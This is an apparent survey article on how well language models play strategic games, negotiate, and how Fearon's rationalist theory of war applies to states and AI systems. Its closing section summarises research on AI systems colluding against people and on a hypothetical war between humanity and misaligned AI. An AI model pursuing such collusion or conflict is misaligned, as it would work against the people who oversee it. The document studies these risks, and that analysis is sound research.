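| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | April–May | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
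| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The newest models are not clearly ahead of those from the spring, because the intervals of the top four overlap and the September models played fewer opponents. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Part of that growth came from higher stakes, since the gap grew by only about a third when Shadarevian and colleagues put all the games on one scale.

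They also computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, made a choice as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions. These results show less than they may seem to, because a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent by avoiding blunders, without understanding the opponent or mixing bluffs in the right proportions. The strongest models nearly always made the same choice in the same situation, where an equilibrium player would have varied its choices. The hardest games are too large to solve on one machine, so for those games the test can rank models but can't show how far they are from perfect play.

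An experiment by Shadarevian and colleagues helps show how much of this skill involves reasoning about the opponent. They had language models write complete strategies as programs, then had other models play against the programs. In some matches, the prompt included the program's strategy. On five solved games, they scored play from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the strategy (sampling error can push a score above 1) and 0.81 when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.01 to 0.71. Both could work out an excellent reply to a strategy they knew, but did worse when they had to guess it. Some of this drop was unavoidable because a single deal offers few clues about the opponent's strategy. In the main tournament, the strong models' lead came mostly from games in which the best action depended on how the rest of the deal would unfold. Their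 lead was smaller in games where more depended on who the opponent was. The ranking therefore mostly reflects planning under uncertainty, and is less informative about how well a model understands another player.

The betting games also leave out much of what makes mixed-motive games hard. In a zero-sum game, a model never has to find a deal that suits both sides, decide whether to trust a promise, or give a rival a tolerable way to back down. Players don't remember earlier hands, so they can't build a reputation or learn an opponent's habits.

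To test whether the ranking from the betting games carried over, the researchers used the same software to build six more games, including a market and a negotiation. Ten models finished in roughly the same order as on the betting games, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and 0.95 for all six together. The correlation was still 0.90 after controlling for results on a general leaderboard, which suggests that general ability alone doesn't explain the match. With only ten models, that estimate is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00). It also reflects only the models' order, which could stay the same in a negotiation even if all of them negotiated badly.

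### Finding where the reasoning fails

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) divides strategic thinking into forming beliefs about others, evaluating possible actions, and choosing an action based on those beliefs. A player can fail at any of these steps, so a final score doesn't show why it lost.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internal computations of three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, to locate their failures in strategic play. As a model processes a prompt, its layers compute long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from those numbers. They also asked the model for the same fact in words. If the probe's prediction is more accurate than the model's answer, the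 numbers contained information that the answer left out.

The probes beat the models' own answers on four of the five hidden facts, so asking a model what it thinks its opponent will do can underestimate what the model has worked out. But the probes were less accurate when more inference was needed. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to tell which from past moves. With the larger models, the probes were right more than 75% of the time when this took one step of inference, but less than 65% of the time when it took two. Guessing would give 50%. In repeated games, the models also revised their beliefs less and less as rounds went by, even when new evidence called for a larger change.

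Acting on the information was a separate problem. The paper's sample prompt offers the model these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Model plays A** | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| **Model plays B** | 9.6 | 7.9 |

B gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so no belief about the opponent would justify choosing A. Yet the history in the same prompt shows the player choosing A in at least two of the first eight rounds. Across 1,000 games with random payoffs, choosing the best reply to the belief the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1, it would have captured 96% of the improvement available over the model's own play. A preference for the letter A explains part of the failure. When A was the best reply, models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best reply, they gave B a much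 lower probability.

Calling the probe's output a "belief" is questionable, because information can be present in a model without the model using it. In these repeated games, the output is also close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that a formula trained on the raw history did nearly as well as the probe at recovering the opponent's strategy. But the finding that the models made poor use of their beliefs doesn't depend on the probe, because choosing the best reply to the belief a model had stated in words would also have earned a higher payoff.

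The three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed with two actions to choose from but reopened with three. The researchers could measure only its stated beliefs, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internal numbers.

Real bargaining requires a player to do several of these at once. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German card game in which four players collect sets of animals over 50 to 60 turns. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth a total of 1,250 (3,750 points) beat two worth a total of 1,800 (3,600 points). Players buy animals at auction, but the auctioneer can keep the card by paying the highest bidder the amount of the bid. A player can also challenge anyone who holds the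 same animal by offering money cards face down. The opponent either takes the money unseen and gives up the animal, or makes a counter-offer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so an offer of three cards may be worth 150 coins or zero.

In May 2026, Müller and Müller reported on 242 games among seven low-cost models and three simple programs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games in the main ranking, where an average player would win 25%. One of the programs, which counts cards and estimates how much money each opponent has left, ranked above the other six models. The models received the same information in their prompts but used it less well. Some bid more than they had, raised their own bids, or started challenges with no money. The better players got more points for each coin and changed their bidding as the game went on, but they didn't spend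 the most.

Müller and Müller tested cheap models rather than flagships and set reasoning effort to low, so a stronger model might avoid most of these mistakes. More thinking seems to help somewhat. In GENSTRAT, all four model families that played with both low and high thinking budgets won more chips with the high one, though the gain was statistically significant for only one family. Among these benchmarks, only GENSTRAT reports scores for models released since mid-2026, so nobody knows whether a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra would make the same bidding mistakes.

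### From games to one-off decisions

The best evidence that a game score predicts anything beyond its own game comes from GENSTRAT, where results in betting games agreed with results in the six new games. But all of those games come with written rules, a list of legal moves and a way to count the winnings. A government deciding whether to match a rival's weapons programme has to work out who the players are, what they want and what its own options are. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can work these things out, which may be most of the problem in the largest decisions.

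Another difference is that a one-off decision produces only one outcome, and a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Shadarevian and colleagues needed about 20,000 paired deals to rank their models, and they still can't say which of the top four is best. Researchers can run a simulated nuclear crisis many times, but the simulation can't show how a real one would have ended.

Game scores could still be informative if, as Dai thinks, high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy. The evidence is mixed. GENSTRAT's ranking of models held up on quite different games, as one would expect if the models differ in some general strategic skill. But Jia and colleagues' depth estimates for the same model ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 across small games, and Sobotka and colleagues found that accuracy fell when an inference took two steps instead of one. Decisions about the next decade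 involve long chains of such inferences. A low game score is probably a better reason to distrust a model's strategic advice than a high score is to trust it.

The altered games suggest a partial test that needs no answer key. An evaluator could ask a model whether a country should match its rival's weapons programme, then ask again with one fact changed, such as the rival agreeing to inspections. People may disagree about the right policy, but most would agree that inspections make a deal more attractive. The evaluator could also change something irrelevant, such as the adviser's supposed sex, and check that the advice stays the same. A model that failed these checks would be a poor adviser. Passing would show that a model responds to the right facts, though it could still give them the wrong weight.

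## Negotiation between AI agents of unequal skill

Suppose a woman would sell her desk for $30 or more, and a man would pay up to $70 for it. These limits are their reservation values, and the prices between them form the bargaining zone. A sale at any price in the zone produces a combined gain of $40, because the desk goes to someone who values it $40 more. The price determines how they divide that gain. If the man switches to a better AI agent and the price falls from $50 to $40, he is $10 better off and she is $10 worse off, but their combined gain is still $40.

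Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total, and creating value means making the total larger. Two agents create value if they reach a deal where a less skilled pair would have walked away. They can also create it by changing the terms. If delivery by Friday is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, adding it raises the total from $40 to $48. An agent can destroy value by talking someone into a deal when there is no bargaining zone. If the seller values the desk at $70 and the buyer values it at $30, any sale leaves the two of them $40 worse off in total.

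In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use s for the seller's reservation value, b for the buyer's and p for the price. The buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, so their total gain is b − s at any price, and the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s). Prices alone can therefore show that one agent claimed more than another, but not how much value a market created.

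### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the market in which the folding bike was sold, and it published the results in April 2026. It gave each of the 69 employees $100 to spend and ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people later exchanged the goods its agents had traded. Those agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

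Random assignment let Anthropic compare results for the same person, or the same object, with each model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
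| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

A couple of dollars is a lot in a market where the median price was $12, and some of the differences were much larger. The folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid it up. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

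The price differences are value claimed from the other side. The two extra deals per person seem more like value created, but each item was unique, so an Opus agent could get more deals just by reaching a buyer before a Haiku agent did. If Opus agents created more deals, the all-Opus markets should have had more of them. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, based on Anthropic's count of 782 across all four. This comparison is rough, because one of the other three was also all-Opus, but it gives no sign that better agents increased the total number of deals. A deal at a good price can also create little value, as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

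The two price effects nearly cancel, so the estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus. Suppose Opus cost each side $1 more per deal. After paying that, the seller would gain $1.68 by switching and the buyer $1.45, whatever the other side used, so both would switch. Both would then be worse off than if they had kept Haiku, the seller by 77 cents and the buyer by $1.23. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unless the better agents also create at least $2 of value per deal.

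The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also showed them what they had bought and sold in each market and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out, which would make it hard for them to ask for rules to protect them. But the survey was too small to show that people can't tell. The preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had shared it.

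Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for it paid 56 cents more, which was also not significant. People chose their own instructions, so this comparison was not randomised.

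Anthropic was studying its own models and staff, and it has a commercial interest in showing that a stronger model is worth paying for. The participants were volunteers who worked together and spent money the company had given them. Anthropic also says its estimates of the price effects could be too high if Opus agents were better at picking promising deals. Because the models were randomly assigned, the results are still good evidence that Opus got better terms than Haiku in this market. They can't show whether the stronger model would also get better terms if the two came from different companies.

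### When the stronger model does not claim more

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a factory that makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop that sells it for $60 have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40.

Here the order quantity determines the two firms' expected joint profit, and the payment divides it between them. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and the spread Liang and Xu used, an order of 80 units gives an expected joint profit of about $2,160. An order of 60, halfway between the two forecasts, gives about $1,795. When the models playing the factory made the first offer, they proposed 60.5 units on average, and the two sides then had to find a better quantity by talking.

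The strongest model from each company, playing against itself, achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The strongest models never did this in self-play. Nearly all of the loss-making contracts came from two older models that don't reason before answering. The third of the weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason and achieved 98.7% of the possible profit, about the same as the strongest models.

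Liang and Xu found the same pattern as Project Deal when both models came from one company. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the joint profit when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when it bought from it. But across companies, a model's strength did not reliably predict its share. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the two sides together earned nearly all of the possible joint profit, but it got only 27% when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Liang and Xu can't say which part of the companies' training produces these differences.

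Of the factors tested, the division depended most on how patient each agent's prompt told it to be. Each round of delay reduced the value of a dollar of profit to 90 cents for a patient agent and to 40 cents for the least patient. The factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and model strength for 8%. An owner can also prompt an agent to be more or less patient than the owner really is. Project Deal found no benefit from aggressive instructions, but those were general requests to haggle, which are much vaguer than a number in a payoff formula.

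Claiming value and creating it can also go together. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 negotiate 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings, with both reservation values private. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions. When a bargaining zone existed, o3 took 77% of the gain as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and it reached agreement in more than 95% of negotiations in either role. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer, yet it reached agreement only 86% of the time and got only 24% of the gain.

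In a third of the negotiations, the buyer valued the item less than the seller did, so there was no bargaining zone and the right result was no deal. When o3, the strongest bargainer, was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. Against a copy of itself, o3 never got such a deal. Each of these sales reduced the total value to the two sides because the item went to someone who valued it less. A better agent for the seller would have helped its owner and increased that total.

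### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to trade things it cares little about for things it cares about a lot. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of the openly available Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal).

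| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score and lowered the seller's. These scores appear to cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal, because they vary too little to include a zero for every failure. If failures count as zero, the two sides' combined score fell from 0.95 when neither side was told what the other wanted to 0.87 when only the seller was told. More negotiations failed when only the seller was told, but with 100 negotiations per condition, that increase could be due to chance.

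The agents seemed to understand the information but had trouble acting on it. Halfway through, well over half of the priorities that an informed buyer had mentioned in its written reasoning were correct. This is weak evidence of skill at reading an opponent, because the list was in the prompt, but agents without a list also did better than chance. Sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted without getting much in return. They gave up their preferred model or interior, yet the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer had given way. Sobotka and colleagues found the same gap between belief and action in much simpler games.

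Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return. This made the offers look more strategic but did not improve the deals. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%. One agent would propose a sensible exchange, the other would answer with a different sensible one, and neither built on the other's offer.

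The final price followed the first price anyone named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about the price. This pattern is called anchoring, and psychologists have found it in people too. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reports it in two stronger models. The correlation between opening and final prices, each measured as a position within the bargaining zone, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

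Those correlations probably exaggerate the effect. The reservation values changed from game to game, but the sellers often opened at a round number, especially 50. Suppose a seller always opened at 50 and always settled at 45. As the zone moved, the positions of both prices within it would shift together, so they would be closely correlated even if the opening offer had no influence. Cosentino and colleagues compared actual prices, which avoids this problem, but an agent that opens high may also be more stubborn. An experimenter would have to set the opening offer at random to find out how much it matters.

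The paper's title refers to Ríos and colleagues' broader challenge to the assumption that better reasoning leads models to a common strategy. Their six models did bargain quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. This is useful evidence that a model's bargaining results can differ from what its general ability would suggest, but it does not show that the models are irrational. Every price in the bargaining zone can be an equilibrium, so two pairs of perfectly rational agents could settle on different prices.

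Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, dealt with the gap between understanding and acting by splitting the work. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They exchange private messages and make promises that don't bind them, then reveal their moves at the same time. A player nearly always needs allies to advance, and can betray them. In Cicero, a separate planning module proposed joint moves, so the language model didn't have to invent a strategy while writing a friendly message. The system competed successfully against people. Cosentino and colleagues recommend a similar approach for today's agents, including an explicit search over sequences of offers.

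*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and more recent models negotiate. The researchers used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 games between people. Discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining territory (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Three fairly small models then wrote replies at 1,000 points in those games. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts at different rates from people, and the model trained most heavily on mathematics and code was the least like a human player. Further training on messages from successful players brought the models closer to the human pattern.

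It is unclear whether human-like messages would make models better negotiators. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in territory gained, and players who are about to gain territory may simply have more plans to discuss. Li and colleagues didn't have the models play whole games, so they couldn't test whether such messages help a model win.

### Would two better agents gain more?

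Replacing a poor agent on each side with a better one can raise the total profit. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible profit than the weakest. Most of the difference came from replacing two models that made bad mistakes, and the best models had almost nothing left to gain. The experiment was easy in that only the buyer had private information and a worthwhile deal always existed. When both sides hide their reservation values and neither knows whether a deal is possible, more skill can reduce the total profit.

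Even one side's skill can reduce the total gain. Suppose the seller who values her desk at $30 can make only one final offer, to a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If she asks for $40, her expected profit is $6. A better seller asks for $65, the most profitable price, and raises her expected profit to $12.25. But she loses the sale if the buyer's value is between $40 and $65, so the expected total gain for the two of them falls from $24.00 to $18.38.

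Bargaining over several rounds can recover some of these deals. A seller who starts at $90 and comes down slowly can sell to one buyer at $80 and to another at $50. Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's strategy this way, which would explain how it claimed so much and still closed most of its deals. The strategy works less well against a buyer who recognizes it and waits for a lower price.

Now suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each side writes down a sealed offer, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote down their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade. But neither has a reason to be honest. If the buyer offers a dollar less than his true value, he saves 50 cents whenever they trade and loses only trades that were worth almost nothing to him.

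One equilibrium of this game has the buyer offer (2/3)b + 8.33 and the seller ask for (2/3)s + 25. They trade only if b is at least $25 higher than s. With values of $70 and $30, the buyer offers $55, the seller asks for $45, and they trade at $50. With values of $60 and $40, the buyer offers $48.33, the seller asks for $51.67, and they don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at $50. Over all possible values, they realise 84% of the possible gains from trade. Two beginners who honestly stated their values would do better than two experts, just as two players who never thought to reason backwards would do better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

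The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no change in the rules can completely solve this problem. Their theorem applies when the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure a worthwhile deal exists. In that case, no trading rules can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens if taking part is voluntary, both sides act in their own interest, and no outsider puts in money. The problem doesn't arise if the ranges don't overlap. For example, if every seller would accept $40 and every buyer would pay $60, a fixed price of $50 always works.

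Giving the buyer and seller a reason to report their values honestly would require outside money. Suppose a platform charged the buyer the value the seller reported, and paid the seller the value the buyer reported. Neither could improve their own price by lying. But if the seller valued the item at $30 and the buyer valued it at $70, the buyer would pay $30, the seller would receive $70, and the platform would lose $40.

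Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best possible system always keeps at least half of the gains from trade, and in some cases can keep only half. In the example with values from $0 to $100, no system beats the 84% that sealed offers achieve.

The theorem applies however intelligent the agents are. It would also apply to a neutral program that collected both limits and picked a fair price, because the owners would have a reason to misreport their limits to the program. Two states in a dispute have the same reason to hide their limits, and misjudging them may lead to war. The models in these experiments can do better than the theoretical bound if they concede more than their own interests justify. Training them to bargain better for their owners could remove that advantage.

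Better agents could still help by making the information less private. An agent that could estimate a buyer's limit accurately from past purchases would lose fewer deals, though it would probably also claim more of the gain from each one. Both sides could also benefit if an agent could prove its owner's limit instead of stating it, but an owner with a generous limit would have little reason to agree to this.

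Larger markets offer another solution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method that the economist Preston McAfee published in 1992 for many buyers and sellers of the same good. The market identifies the worthwhile trades, drops the one with the smallest gain if necessary, and uses the excluded offers to set the price for everyone else. Traders then do best by bidding honestly, and little is lost because the market drops at most one trade. This could work for agents buying computing time, but not for agents negotiating over a single second-hand bike.

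Rules like these also depend on agents recognising when honesty is best. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put two models in an auction where a bidder can never gain by bidding anything other than its true value. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials, although the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most.

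## Whether better reasoners fight less and cooperate more

If a buyer and a seller can't agree on the price of a desk, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the desk. If two states can't agree, they may go to war, which destroys lives and property that both sides wanted to keep. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that reason well would ever fight. Both sides know in advance that a war will be destructive, so both would gain by agreeing on a division that reflects its likely result without fighting.

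Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p. Whoever wins, A would lose a and B would lose b from the fighting, measured as fractions of the territory's value. A expects p − a from war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b.

If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it is the same idea as the bargaining zone in the desk sale. Its width is always a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

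The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide what they are fighting over. A throne is hard to divide, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who would be king of Spain. In principle the states could have drawn lots, which would have given each side a chance of winning without the death and expense of war. But the loser of a lottery may still prefer to fight, which helps explain why Powell (2006) treats disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems. The model also treats each state as a single actor that suffers its own losses in war. A leader who reasons perfectly might still start a war if the losses fall on soldiers and citizens.

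Fearon finds two main explanations for war between states that do bear its costs. The states may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Better reasoning can help with some of these problems and make others worse.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts A's chance at only 0.35. B then expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from war and will let A have at most 0.45. A won't accept less than 0.5, so no deal exists. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the combined cost of war. Here the difference is 0.25, and the combined cost is 0.2.

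The two sides may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated and leaders may misjudge it or believe their own propaganda about their soldiers' courage. Following Harsanyi, Fearon argues that perfectly rational actors with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. Better reasoning should therefore reduce such disagreements. If both sides came within 0.1 of the true probability, their estimates would differ by at most 0.2, which is no more than the cost of fighting.

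But each side may also know things the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. It could not simply tell the Russians what it knew, because they had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped them counter it.

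A good reasoner who lacks the other side's secrets can still learn from its behaviour. If a supposedly weak opponent refuses to back down, it may know something that makes it more likely to win. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning for this reason, although they often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. He suggested that limits on people's reasoning may therefore cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do.

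If Fearon is right, this is probably the best reason in his theory to expect better strategists to fight less. An AI adviser could ask what the other side would have to know for its behaviour to make sence, a question human leaders seem rarely to have asked about military strength. The only evidence that they rarely asked it is that Fearon hadn't found such reasoning in the records, and some leaders may have reasoned this way without writing it down.

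### Not knowing how much the other side will bear

States can agree on their chances of winning and still go to war. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. A seizes part of the territory, and B then either accepts the loss or fights.

If A takes 0.6, B never has a reason to fight, since it keeps 0.4 and could not expect more from war. If A takes 0.7, B fights whenever its cost is below 0.1, which is a third of the time. A gets 0.7 in the other two thirds and expects 0.5 from the wars, so it averages 0.63, the most it can get from any share. A state that calculated its best move would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of war, though a more cautious state could guarantee peace by taking 0.6. The woman selling the desk faced the same choice when she raised her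 price to $65 and lost some buyers.

Being better at judging the opponent has a different effect. If A knew exactly how much war would cost B, it would take 0.6 plus that amount, and B would never fight. On average, A would get 0.75 and B would get 0.25, compared with 0.32 for B when A had to guess. An AI system that was very good at judging how much an opponent would concede could therefore prevent wars and still leave the opponent worse off than if the system had guessed and risked war.

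B can't solve the problem by announcing how determined it is. If some statement persuaded A to take less, B would make that statement however determined it really was, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia did warn Germany that it would not tolerate an attack, but the warning had little effect.

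A state's warning is more believable if it involves doing something a less determined state would avoid. Mobilising an army can show resolve for this reason, but it also makes war more likely. States may therefore have to risk fighting to show that they would fight. Greater intelligence doesn't make words alone believable when a bluffing state would say the same thing as an honest one.

This also limits what anyone can predict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, A can calculate that its demand has a one-in-three chance of leading to war, but it can't tell whether war will follow this time, because that depends on what B is hiding.

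### Promises that neither side can enforce

Good reasoning can lead to war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose a declining state would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.1 chance tomorrow. The disputed territory is worth 1 in each period, the winner of a war today keeps it for both, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the declining state fights today, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

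If the declining state doesn't fight, the most its rival can give it today is the whole territory, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival would have a 0.9 chance of winning and would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it would leave the declining state at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, so it attacks.

Both states would have preferred to give the declining state 0.7 in each period. The declining state would have received 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. But the rising state can't credibly promise today to accept 0.3 tomorrow, when it could expect 0.8 by fighting.

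A short-sighted declining state would have avoided this war. Considering only the present, it would have accepted any share above 0.6, and its rival would have accepted any split that left the declining state less than 0.8. Fearon's own version has unlimited periods but works in much the same way. He points out that fear of the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger is enough to make the declining state fight, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

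Better reasoners might find a way to make the promise credible. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. In the example, if the rising state could limit its growth so that its rival still had a 0.2 chance tomorrow, the rival could get up to 0.3 then. Peace would be worth up to 1.3 to the rival, as much as war. European states once followed a similar practice, expecting a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains.

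A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did, and war again costs each side 0.1. A would attack unless it got a share of at least 0.6, but B would attack rather than let A have more than 0.55. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play doesn't remove the temptation, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the shooter. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, but it leaves less room for a deal when there are other problems.

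### Conflicts involving advanced AI

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) considered whether very capable AI systems would avoid fighting even without technical work to prevent it. Their essay, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, is part of a series for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale conflict between AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with broadly human abilities. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines a conflict as costly if all the parties would have preferred some other outcome. Such conflicts raise Fearon's puzzle again, for AI systems instead of states.

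Two programs might be able to prove facts about themselves that states can only assert, or bind themselves in ways the other can check. If so, they could solve problems of both information and commitment. But Clifton and colleagues see two obstacles. Stopping to install such safeguards may be risky when several groups are racing to build powerful systems, and there may be basic computational limits on what one system can verify about another.

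Even perfect verification would leave other causes of conflict. Two systems could fail to coordinate on one of several good deals, or they could want conflict, for example out of spite. If A and B valued each other's losses as much as their own gains, the costs of war would no longer create a range of splits that both preferred to fighting. Better reasoning would not change this, because each side would be getting what it wanted.

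Alignment may not solve the problem either. An aligned system might still adopt a way of bargaining that its overseers would reject if they thought about it carefully, and it could be too late to change it. Training might also make even a misaligned system less spiteful. Clifton and colleagues describe these possibilities but leave open how likely they are. They also note that making AI systems better at cooperating could help them collude against people.

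Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a war between humanity and AI systems that can reason strategically, are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with ours. It excludes much stronger systems, because they could defeat humanity with almost no losses and so would have little reason to negotiate.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be docile and so treat human victory as certain. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake, these people would offer the AI systems a share of at most 0.1, and systems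 that put their own chance of victory above 0.2 would refuse.

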